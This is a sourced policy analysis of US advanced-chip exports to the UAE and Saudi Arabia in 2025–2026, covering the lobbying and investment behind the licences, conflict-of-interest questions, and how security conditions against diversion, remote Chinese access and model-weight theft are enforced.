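The idea also spread beyond Sacks's office. Fortune (2025) quotes Lutnick as wanting Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as wanting to stop Huawei from building a "digital Belt and Road". Both were defending sales to China, but the same argument applies equally to sales to Abu Dhabi.

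This resemblance does not prove that the officials learned the argument from Huang. Sacks had spent years as a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists commonly believe that the product with the most users wins. Nvidia was also not the only company making the case. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) noted that several company executives had made Sacks's point about China catching up when they lobbied against the Biden rules. It would be natural for any of them to believe that their own company's product should be the standard. Huang more likely gave better arguments to an official who already leaned his way than changed a sceptic's mind.

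Sacks also had a reason for the Gulf deals that was not part of Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch. He wanted a good part of the Gulf states' money to fund American AI, while Huang was encouraging their rulers to spend it on AI of their own. On a podcast in May 2025, Sacks asked whether Americans wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank" for American AI or for Chinese AI, according to Mediaite's *Steve Witkoff at Center of Shady Crypto Deal Enriching Trump Family*.

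The market-share argument is weak because Huawei had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. The UAE alone could reportedly import up to 500,000 US AI chips a year. Nvidia's chips were also scarce, so sending them to Abu Dhabi usually meant that another customer had to wait, and the American share of the world's computing power barely changed. In 2025, the argument supported keeping the Gulf as a future customer but gave little reason to hurry. It is stronger over five or ten years, if Huawei can expand production.

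### The July 2025 export order

On 23 July 2025 Trump turned the argument into a government programme with an executive order on exporting the American AI technology stack. The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government would support the packages it selected with diplomacy and financing such as loans and guarantees. The companies would still have to comply with export controls. In October Commerce began asking industry how the programme should work.

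The order came more than two months after the Gulf agreements, so it cannot have caused them. Officials also gave it little credit when they explained later approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department said the sales to G42 and Humain were consistent with the AI Action Plan, which Trump had released on the same day as the order. It also promised to keep supporting exports of the American stack to both countries, but it presented the approvals as a result of the two bilateral partnerships. When BIS explained in July 2026 why approved companies in the UAE could have chips without a licence, it cited the framework of May 2025.

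By late 2026, the programme had played no visible part in the largest Gulf chip sales, which went through separate agreements and ordinary licensing. It matters as evidence mainly because it made Nvidia's argument official policy for every friendly country, including those with no sovereign wealth fund and no war in which they could help.

### Licences in exchange for investment

In March 2025, before the May agreement, Sheikh Tahnoon went to Washington, partly to ask for easier access to Nvidia chips, and the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States on technology, energy and infrastructure. The pledge is more than twice the country's annual economic output, so it is best treated as an ambition. Hawkins and colleagues report that the pledge still helped the UAE's case. Sacks then spent several days in the UAE before Trump's visit and met Tahnoon there.

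Reporters gave different reasons for the delay in the five months before BIS issued its first licences. In July, investingLive relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials were holding up the deal because they feared the chips would end up in China. Mezha's account of the same dispute says it centred on G42's share and that Commerce did not then plan to let the company have chips. In August, The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing* cited Reuters as reporting that the licensing bureau was so short of staff and direction that thousands of applications were stuck.

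Early in October the Journal reported a third reason. Lutnick had supported the deal at first, but he was now pressing the Emiratis to finalise their American investments before his department authorised any deliveries, according to TipRanks. Huang and Sacks were both frustrated. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* quotes a White House spokesman as saying that Sacks and Lutnick were both "working diligently to get deals done", and reports that an Nvidia executive had no concerns about progress.

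A week later the US issued the first licences, for American customers such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Arabian Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that the approval followed concrete plans by the UAE to invest a matching amount in America.

These reports rest on anonymous sources, but together they make a strong case that Commerce used the licences as leverage, because they describe a condition being set and met before the licences were granted. The backlog at BIS may have slowed everything down, but it does not explain why Oracle's chips went ahead while G42's did not. Security worries do explain that, and they could have played a part alongside Lutnick's demands. Huang's role is harder to explain, since Lutnick kept him waiting even though he had the support of the president and Sacks.

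### The war with Iran

By the time BIS changed the UAE's status in July 2026, the Emiratis could offer aid in the Iran war as well as money. Tahnoon and other officials had lobbied for chips for years, and they approached the White House again after the United States went to war with Iran that February. They took India as their model, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, citing the Wall Street Journal. India had gained trade benefits after the United States made it a major defence partner in 2016.

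The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives two main reasons for the upgrade: the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The war can explain the timing, but the status alone cannot, because the UAE had held it since September 2024.

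BIS also cited commercial reasons in the Federal Register notice. It described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. According to the press release, the UAE had also reaffirmed its promise to match its data centres with investment in American ones, a condition Lutnick set in 2025.

The contents of the rule support BIS's stated reason for it, a military partnership with the UAE. An agency's stated reasons deserve some suspicion, since a military partnership is more respectable to cite publicly than a lobbying campaign or a president's friendship. But the rule lifted restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes and made it easier to send the country military items, and neither change was needed to sell more Nvidia chips.

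The war is a less convincing reason for the chip provisions. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but that this did not mean it could keep a data centre secure. Helping against Iran is also no particular reason to favour G42 over other Emirati companies. Most likely, the war gave the Emiratis a good moment to ask for something they already wanted, and American officials who favoured the sales could now present them as a reward for an ally.

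### Abu Dhabi's money in the Trump family's businesses

Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, one of the Trump family's main cryptocurrency companies. A company tied to Tahnoon received 49 per cent of the shares, a stake that became public about a year later. *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that World Liberty confirmed the transaction and that both lieutenants held senior positions at G42.

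The second deal went through MGX, which Tahnoon chairs. In the spring of 2025 MGX agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and to pay with USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty issues. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. MGX was buying into Binance, so accounts that call this a $2 billion investment in World Liberty are misleading. World Liberty gained by holding the dollars behind the tokens. An issuer typically puts such reserves into safe assets and keeps the interest, so $2 billion at 4 per cent would earn World Liberty $80 million a year while the tokens went unredeemed. The Decoder's *UAE poured billions into Trump-linked crypto firm as U.S. weighed chip deal* also puts the annual return in the tens of millions.

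World Liberty announced MGX's use of the token about two weeks before Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, had founded the company, and Witkoff was urging colleagues to let the UAE have the chips. The New York Times' *5 Takeaways From The Times’s Investigation Into 2 Giant Deals Involving Trump* (2025) found that some of the same people negotiated the two deals at the same time, but found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. Fiacc Larkin worked for G42 and World Liberty simultaneously.

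Sacks also had potential conflicts of interest. He was still working as an investor while he helped lead the talks, and the early backers of his firm, Craft Ventures, included an Abu Dhabi state fund that Tahnoon oversees. The White House gave him ethics waivers that acknowledged the potential conflict and let him take part. Three ethics lawyers told the Times that the transactions broke long-standing norms on separating public duties from private business. Such a breach would be serious, but it would not by itself show that private interests changed the policy.

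Everyone involved denies a connection:

- **The White House** said that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children, that Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal and that Witkoff "did not participate" in the negotiations. It did not dispute that Witkoff had discussed the deal in meetings and pushed colleagues to finish it. A person close to him told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was briefed on the G42 talks as envoy but was not involved in them.
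- **World Liberty** called any claim that the $500 million deal had to do with the administration's chip decisions "100% false".
- **G42** told the Times it was committed to safeguards and to working with the Americans to keep US technology out of the wrong hands.

Trump himself told a Times reporter in May 2025 that he knew nothing about the $2 billion transaction.

The July 2026 rule revived the argument because in it BIS promised to review MGX's applications favourably. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule corrupt and cited Trump's financial disclosure, which she said showed a $263 million windfall related to the World Liberty stake. She and other Senate Democrats asked for hearings. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) points out that the rule contains no evidence that the dealings influenced Commerce. Six weeks later, The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49%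 stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) reported another stake, this time in the family's bank venture. The White House again said there were no conflicts of interest.

The sentence about MGX is the most suggestive detail in the rule. MGX is the only company BIS named for favourable review, and BIS gave no reason for choosing it. The choice may have an innocent explanation, since MGX is a large investor in AI and a partner in Stargate.

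### What the order of events rules out

The table sets each main decision beside the events that came shortly before it.

| US decision | What came before it |
|---|---|
| May 2025: end of the Diffusion Rule's enforcement; Gulf agreements | Nvidia's campaign against the rule; the $1.4 trillion pledge; the World Liberty and USD1 deals |
| October 2025: licences for American operators in the UAE | Concrete Emirati plans for matching investment |
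| November 2025: 35,000 GB300 equivalents each for G42 and Humain | The Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington |
| July 2026: licence-free chips for approved UAE entities | Emirati help in the war with Iran; a renewed promise of matching investment |

All three explanations fit what happened in May 2025, so that month is a poor test of which is right. An event unrelated to lobbying by Nvidia or the Emiratis may have mattered as much as any of them. In early April Trump fired six members of the National Security Council staff on the advice of Laura Loomer, a conservative activist who considered them insufficiently loyal to him. One was David Feith, who had been arguing for tighter limits on the UAE's chips. According to the Times, his removal left Sacks with enough influence to overcome the remaining objections.

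The October licensing is more informative. BIS licensed the American operators first and made G42 wait until November, ten months after Tahnoon's $500 million investment. If the money had simply bought chips for G42, the company should have been near the front of the queue. The administration also held up Tahnoon's chips while pressing the UAE for more investment, which it would have been unlikely to do if he controlled it. The dates don't rule out that the money bought less specific favors, such as a friendly hearing or the benefit of the doubt on China.

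The Saudi approval complicates the bargaining explanation. Humain waited six months for its licence, about as long as G42, although the dispute over matching investment concerned the UAE. Its approval came the day after the US and Saudi governments signed their AI partnership. Commerce may have held the approval for the crown prince's visit, or it may have decided to treat both Gulf companies alike. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) credited "sustained engagement between both governments" for the UAE's authorization and listed Emirati investments in America. He did not mention Nvidia's role, but an ambassador would be expected to credit the governments.

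BIS's decision in July 2026 to upgrade the UAE but not Saudi Arabia is the strongest evidence against the view that Nvidia's selling was decisive. Huang had courted both countries, appeared with both leaders and sold both the same idea. Saudi Arabia had embraced it at least as eagerly, with plans for 600,000 chips. In the Journal's account of the decision, it was Emirati officials who lobbied the White House.

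The comparison is much less useful for separating state bargaining from private ties. The UAE had given wartime help, which BIS chose to reward, and had promised to match its own data centres with others in America, but its national security adviser, Tahnoon, also owned part of World Liberty. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had likewise put $2 billion into the private equity firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, in 2021, after Trump's first term. If such investments reliably produced chip licences, Humain should have done better. That counts somewhat against the private explanation, though the Saudi investment is only loosely comparable to a stake that Tahnoon bought days before Trump's second inauguration.

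### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia briefly lost the man who had made its case in Washington and the Gulf when Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after news reports of extramarital affairs. One was reportedly with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset. The Justice Department was already investigating Megaspeed for possible chip smuggling, and the company says its business is lawful.

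Nvidia's board did not at first intend to bring Jensen Huang back, but it voted unanimously to do so on 23 November, citing advice from senior levels of the US government that he posed no national security risk. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Trump had publicly called for Huang's return and told CNBC that he had spoken to the board and "convinced them". The board also had a strong reason of its own, because the share price had fallen sharply. It rose more than 30 per cent on the day of the announcement. Trump also told the company to continue investigating its compliance with export controls, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026).

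The episode confirms how close Huang and the president are, which lends general support to the argument that Nvidia's persuasion shaped policy. It also weakens Huang's position, because a chief executive who owes his job partly to the president will find it harder to oppose him the next time the government wants to hold back licences or take something in return for them.

In an article published five days before Huang returned to the job, two specialists told Hancock what Huang's departure would change for the Gulf. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called Huang the public face of the sovereign AI pitch and thought his relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly. He expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but focus more on compliance and announce fewer spectacular deals. Mohammed Soliman thought the existing deals were safe and the overall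 direction would stay the same, but said that "losing him as the main driver takes something off the table".

Huang's return removes the reason for most of these predictions. Winter-Levy may still be right about compliance, because the board is still investigating Huang and, the week before it reinstated him, set up a committee to oversee national security policy and export controls.

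## The security conditions and how they are enforced

US officials have defended the Gulf chip sales by pointing to strict security conditions, but most of those conditions are secret. Outsiders know them mainly from press releases and the promises of the companies that have to follow them. In July 2026, BIS let G42 import chips without a licence, so any security conditions written into the company's licences need another legal basis.

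The known safeguards look fairly strong against theft or resale of the chips, but much weaker against a Chinese company renting them over a network.

### The public conditions and the unpublished ones

In May 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and prevent the diversion of US technology, KSL reported. Under the two governments' joint framework, published by the US Department of Commerce, the Abu Dhabi campus would meet "robust US security standards". The published text mentions joint commitments without listing them, so it is unclear whether the UAE agreed to pass new laws or only to enforce existing ones.

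Ambassador Al Otaiba gave more detail later that month in a statement published in UAE Perspectives' *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). He said approved Emirati organisations would keep American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment" (RTE), with physical and cybersecurity protocols, regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. He did not name the auditors or promise to publish their findings.

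G42 developed the RTE with guidance from the two governments. G42 lists the RTE's main parts as limits on who can enter the site or log in, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated machines from others. The company says these controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures for its own computer systems. This is a weaker claim than saying the controls have passed an audit against the catalogue.

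In the same announcement, G42 said it intends to build two further safeguards. One would verify each chip's location, and the other would use cryptography to track what the chips are doing.

The Commerce Department said the November 2025 approvals required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements on the day it announced the approvals, Pietsch reported, so some details may not have been settled. G42 said the RTE would govern the licensed chips and was "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. The phrase could mean that BIS inspected and approved the system, or only that G42 designed it to follow the guidelines.

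The Middle East Institute called the November wording a "vague mandate" and urged Commerce to publish the requirements. Keeping some of them secret seems reasonable, since a plan of the cameras and guard posts would help a thief. The reason for secrecy is less clear for the rules on which customers may rent the chips.

Humain's only specific public promise is to buy no Huawei equipment. In October 2025, three weeks before Humain's approval, Tareq Amin said this was one of the detailed guarantees the company had given American officials. "In our case, I will never do that," he told an interviewer, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The other guarantees are unpublished, and Amin may have privately made a promise that covers more than this one Chinese supplier.

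### Chips leaving the data centre

A buyer could divert chips to China before or after installing them, or hand them to an unapproved company nearby. The licence or the list of approved entities determines who may receive the chips, and transferring them to anyone else generally requires US permission.

Several parties could detect a breach. The exporter has to check where its goods are going, and G42 has promised audits. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, according to the Federal Register notice of July 2026, and works with Emirati authorities to stop smugglers from using the country's ports and airports. The UAE also has an Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation, which Al Otaiba cited in an article for Fox News as evidence that the country took the matter seriously. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) says the UAE is the only Gulf country with a system of controls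 on goods that have both civilian and military uses.

David Sacks gave the best-known defence of the sales in June 2025. He said the chips come in racks about eight feet tall that weigh around two tons, so nobody can smuggle them out in a briefcase, and an inspector can visit the data centre and count them. This is a good argument, because G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which one person could count in an afternoon.

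The inspector would also need to look inside the racks. A GB300 rack holds its GPUs in 18 trays of four, and a dishonest operator could replace a tray with a dummy. Checking serial numbers and testing whether every chip responds over the network would help. Sacks's argument is also weaker for the part of Humain's October 2026 plan that consists of about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. These come in servers of eight, so there would be about 750 servers, each small enough to fit in a van.

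G42's planned location checks could find a missing chip faster than an inspection visit. In one widely discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 km away. Southern China is nearly 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from there would take about 60 milliseconds. G42 has not said which method it will use.

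Hussain wants the two governments to make chip trackers a formal part of their rules. He cites an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities were already hiding trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert.

Someone who diverts chips in wilful violation of US export law can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $2 billion for 35,000 chips at Reuters' price. But the United States would have trouble imprisoning the managers of G42, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi. G42 probably has more to fear from BIS barring it from receiving controlled American goods, which would cut off its supply of new chips.

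Public evidence that chips have been diverted from the Gulf is thin. In early 2025, Reuters reported an allegation of smuggling through the UAE, but it did not concern G42 or Humain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) still warned its clients of "significant risks" of export-control and sanctions evasion in the UAE.

Chinese companies also had an easier way to get chips elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* relays a South China Morning Post report that some of them bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and believed this was legal. One source thought they had probably bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way. This would have been harder in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because exporters needed a licence to sell to any buyer there.

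### Chinese customers using chips remotely

A Chinese AI developer could use the chips without owning them. It could open an account with a Gulf cloud company, upload its data, train a model for two months and download the result. An inspector's count and location checks would not detect this, because every chip would still be in place.

Sacks's argument therefore does not address remote access, a risk that critics of the July 2026 rule raised immediately. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) pointed out that a Chinese client would not need to import the newest chips if it could lease computing power from an Emirati data centre.

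Until July, the main protection was in the export licences. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that they limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE, and that these limits ended when the licences no longer applied. The exact terms are not public, so it is hard to know how much protection they gave. They may have banned all Chinese customers, or only those above a certain size.

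The remaining rule was narrow. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that exporters might need a licence if they knew both that someone would use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese company and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The rule did not cover models for other purposes, such as a shopping assistant. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know, so a supplier could not avoid the rule by refusing to ask questions.

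The distinction is hard to apply to general-purpose models. A company may train a language model to answer customers' questions, and an intelligence agency may later use it to translate documents or write software. The data centre's operator could have been unaware of any military purpose when it accepted the job.

The list of approved entities did not close the gap either. Every end user of a licence-free chip in the UAE has to be on the list, but US export rules define an end user as someone abroad who receives the goods and ultimately uses them. A company that rents a GPU over a network never receives it, so the requirement does not exclude Chinese renters. Core42 could be the only end user of a rack even if a hundred other companies were running programs on it.

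On 19 November 2026, BIS began to control remote access directly, which gave it a legal basis for restricting Chinese customers without relying on a chip licence. This fixed what seems to have been the most serious weakness of the July rule. For about four months before that, G42 could import unlimited chips, while the only published US limit on Chinese renters concerned weapons and military intelligence. G42 may have turned Chinese customers away anyway, under the RTE or its contracts with American partners.

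Enforcing the new control will be harder than counting racks. Suppose a small firm in Singapore rents 5,000 GPUs, a seventh of the number in G42's 2025 approval, for three months. A company in Hong Kong pays the bill, and the engineers connect through a private network that hides their location. The firm might be a front for a Chinese developer or an ordinary start-up with a foreign investor. To tell which, someone has to examine its ownership, payments and login records, most of which the cloud company holds.

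BIS's officer in the UAE can ask to visit a building, but a visit would not show who is logged in. Humain's licence may require it to disclose its customers, but the text of the licence's reporting requirements is secret. G42 has promised continuous visibility into the "authorized use" of its chips and "structured engagement channels" with regulators. This would be a strong safeguard if it gave BIS regular access to customer records, but BIS would still depend on G42's honesty if the company only presented its own figures at a meeting every few months.

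Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, was more hopeful. He thought G42's planned system could be "unprecedented" in the assurance it gave American policymakers about access to the chips, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

### Theft of model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for training, and can usually remove its safety restrictions. Weights are also far easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a thumb-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit it in under 15 minutes.

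American companies will want to serve advanced models from the Gulf, as Microsoft was already doing in 2025. Each data centre that holds these models is another place where a spy could try to steal a copy.

The relevant public safeguards are the RTE's access controls, monitoring and separation of machines. A well-run data centre would limit how much data can leave, so that transferring a terabyte at night would set off an alarm. Audits can check whether those limits exist, but they are much less likely to reveal whether a skilled foreign intelligence service has got round them. The only visible sign of a theft might be a copy of the model running somewhere else.

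The owner of a model's weights has the strongest reason to check that they are secure. OpenAI could lose a product worth billions of dollars if its weights were stolen, so it will probably demand good security from G42 or run its own. This is an advantage of having American tenants, and Al Otaiba cited their involvement as a protection against unauthorised access. Their involvement does less to protect a smaller developer that has no security team in Abu Dhabi.

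US export law does little to protect model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced unpublished weights, but BIS stopped enforcing it before companies had to comply. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States, and the victim could sue, but neither prosecution nor a lawsuit is likely to recover weights that a foreign government already has.

Just Security argues that model weights may have become harder to protect since July, because the US government now has less visibility, less legal authority and less room to act in the Gulf. The loss of visibility and legal authority follows if the licences required regular security reports, which seems likely from Commerce's wording. It is unclear how much protection those reports gave, since a company can file them on time and still have poor security.

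### Insiders and Chinese equipment

An employee with the right password can get past many of the controls that stop an outsider. A technician might copy model weights or switch off logging, and an account manager might approve a customer who should have failed the checks. The RTE addresses this risk by screening staff and limiting each person's access to what the job requires.

Screening is particularly difficult in the UAE because many skilled workers come from abroad, so security officers have to rely on records from many other countries. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated domestically, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's. G42 has not published its screening standard or said whether American officials can reject a candidate.

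Chinese equipment poses a similar risk, since a supplier that maintains a network switch or storage system may be able to access the data passing through it. G42 says it has removed Chinese hardware from its systems. Humain's promise about Huawei covers only what Humain itself buys, and its data centres connect to the outside world through other companies' telecoms networks.

An inspector can check for Chinese equipment fairly easily by comparing purchase records with what is in the building. Finding a disloyal employee is much harder, and the first sign might be an unexplained gap in the logs.

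The penalty for Humain would depend on whether BIS made its promise a condition of the licence. If it did, buying a Huawei switch could violate US export law. If Amin only gave his word to officials, they could refuse the next licence but would probably have no case for a fine. For G42, the most direct consequence would be losing its place on the list.

### What remains when a buyer needs no licence

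Licence conditions are enforceable because breaking them violates export law. BIS cannot attach such conditions when G42 buys chips without a licence. Just Security concludes that G42 can now buy very large numbers of chips without the security conditions that Commerce put on earlier shipments.

Even the chips that G42 received before July 2026 may be free of these conditions. Under section 750.7(i) of the export regulations, continuing licence conditions generally stop binding the exporter once the same goods can be exported without a licence. On a plain reading, this would apply to those earlier chips, although BIS did not discuss the question in its notice. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advised exporters to check promptly whether they could move existing licensed shipments to a licence exception, which also suggests that the old arrangements may not last.

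BIS stressed that a place on the list does not override part 744 of the regulations, which restricts exports for particular uses and users. Covington notes that exporters therefore still need a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company in the UAE. The rule on training models for weapons or military intelligence also still applies. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check the end users as well as the purchaser, and to continue their usual checks for sanctions and restricted parties.

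Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also cites the bans on conspiracy, evasion and helping others break the rules. It notes that General Prohibition 10 forbids a company to deal in goods when it knows that a violation has happened or is about to. Awareness of a high probability of a violation counts as knowledge, so Nvidia would be taking a legal risk if it kept supplying a customer after strong signs of smuggling, even if nobody had proved it.

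But these rules are mostly prohibitions. They forbid G42 to pass chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory, but they do not require it to screen its technicians, keep logs for a set time or send BIS regular reports. A licence can impose those duties, but without one they depend mainly on G42's own promises.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) disputes press reports that the July rule removed licensing requirements, and says the rule mainly widened access to licence exceptions. This is right for military goods and satellites but less helpful for AI chips, which the approved entities can receive without a licence or an exception.

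BIS expects American companies to use the STA exception to import thermal cameras for guarding their Emirati data centres. STA requires the exporter and the recipient to exchange written assurances and keep extra records. Oddly, the chips that the cameras protect can be imported without those steps, even though they are worth far more.

| | G42 and Core42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for new advanced chips | Not needed until 6 April 2027 | Needed |
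| Security conditions in a licence | None on licence-free chips | Yes, but unpublished |
| The buyer's own promises | The RTE; location and usage tracking planned | "Detailed guarantees", including no Huawei equipment |
| Part 744 and the ban on evasion | Apply | Apply |
| BIS's most direct response to a breach | Removal from the list | Refusal or withdrawal of a licence |

The list gives BIS considerable informal power over G42. Rules of this kind are exempt from the usual public notice and waiting period, so BIS could remove a company as quickly as it added one. If the April 2027 deadline requires G42 to apply again, BIS could also ask for proof that the RTE works, access to customer records, or commitments covering the chips G42 already has. But an administration that regards the UAE as a valued wartime partner might not want to make these demands.

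Greenberg Traurig calls the application process "undefined" and notes that BIS has not explained what an application should contain. Morgan Lewis expects the security systems that some Emirati companies built for earlier licences to shape what officials require of the next applicants. The RTE could then remain a standard for applicants in practice, even though no published rule requires it.

The security conditions may also rest on contracts. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with security assurances, and OpenAI or Oracle can insist on rules for any site they use. A contract may be quite effective, because the American company has staff in the building and can leave. But normally only the parties can enforce it, and they may prefer to settle quietly rather than endanger the whole project with a public dispute, so the government may never hear of a breach.

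Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. That would give the US government greater oversight of G42 and would replace the lost conditions better than another voluntary framework. Until that happens, the US has tighter control over Humain than over G42 in one respect, because BIS can still write new conditions into each Saudi licence.

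### The dispute over whether this is enough

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led White House policy on chip export controls under President Biden, made the sharpest criticism of the July rule. He warned that the UAE would become one of the world's most important computing hubs and "a backdoor for China", according to The Edge Singapore. He considered the US chip shortage the most important problem, and better security in the Gulf would not ease it, because every chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one an American company cannot use.

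Members of Congress have raised similar concerns about China. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* reports that Senator Warren wanted Lutnick to testify about the rule's national security risks. Just Security notes that lawmakers had earlier repeated US intelligence agencies' warnings about the UAE's relationship with Beijing. It also found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments in return for the July upgrade.

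The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the upgrade partly by citing the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. G42 had argued since 2025 that it could be trusted to own advanced chips as well as house them, a case it made after Washington reportedly left it out of the first licences (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). In July 2026 Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, rejected "inaccurate" commentary on the new rule, and the company said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

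G42's best argument that it will follow the conditions is probably its own interest. It needs American chips every year and could lose the whole business over a single proven diversion. That gives it a strong reason to guard the racks, because a missing rack is easy to prove. It has less reason to investigate a profitable customer with a complicated ownership structure, since outsiders are much less likely to discover the truth.

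Much therefore depends on how closely BIS checks. The Capitol Forum reported in July 2026, days after G42 gained licence-free access, that the head of the agency has said its enforcement side is understaffed. BIS can visit a handful of very large buildings with few people, but it needs many more to trace thousands of cloud customers through layers of holding companies.

Hussain proposed that the United States encourage compliance by basing the UAE's chip imports each year on how often and when diversions had occurred. This would have fitted the reported annual limit of 500,000 chips fairly well. The July rule made the proposal harder to carry out because BIS no longer approves G42's shipments in instalments that it could reduce.

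Congress has considered making some checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported. For the Gulf, the bill's main advantage is that it would cover chips even for a buyer like G42 that needs no licence. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern, so it was less relevant to the Gulf, though it reflected McGuire's worry about shortages. Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025 without either measure. Location checks would help mainly against smuggling, because they would not show who is renting a chip in Abu Dhabi.

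## How much control the buying country gains

The controls that reassure the US government also limit what the UAE and Saudi Arabia can do with their machines. Nvidia argues that a country should own the production of its intelligence, but owning a data centre gives it little control if someone else can stop the data centre from working. A practical test of control is who can withhold each thing the data centre needs.

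By this test, both countries firmly control their electricity and the models they have already trained. They share control of the data centres and the data inside them with American companies and courts. They have very little control over the supply of new chips, because the US government can stop it and all their main suppliers are American.

### Who can say no

| What the data centre needs | UAE | Saudi Arabia | United States and its companies |
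|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and spare parts | Keeps what it has installed | Keeps what it has installed | Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers can refuse to sell |
| Software for the chips | Keeps its installed copies | Keeps its installed copies | Nvidia controls CUDA and its updates |
| US export permission | Government agencies need no licence; G42 needs none until April 2027 | Needs a licence for every shipment | BIS can refuse a licence or change the rules |
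| An operator | Core42 runs its own cloud | Humain runs its own cloud | OpenAI and Oracle are to run Stargate UAE; AWS plans to run its Riyadh site |
| Law governing the data | Emirati law applies | Saudi law applies | US law also applies to American operators |
| AI models | Falcon, Jais and K2 Think | Allam | OpenAI and xAI control their own models |
| Electricity | Controls the supply | Controls the supply | Sets conditions on nuclear cooperation with the UAE |

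A refusal to sell more chips would take effect slowly, because Nvidia cannot take back those it has sold and the buyer could keep using them. If 5 per cent failed each year, a cluster of 35,000 chips would still have about 30,000 working after three years. Their age would be a bigger problem, since competitors with newer chips would get far more work out of the same electricity.

Losing Nvidia's software support would also hurt the buyer gradually. It could keep running its copy of CUDA, but without security fixes or support for newer chips. It could switch to AMD or Intel, although *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) warns that this would require extensive rewriting of code. Switching would be difficult but feasible, and Humain already rents out AMD systems.

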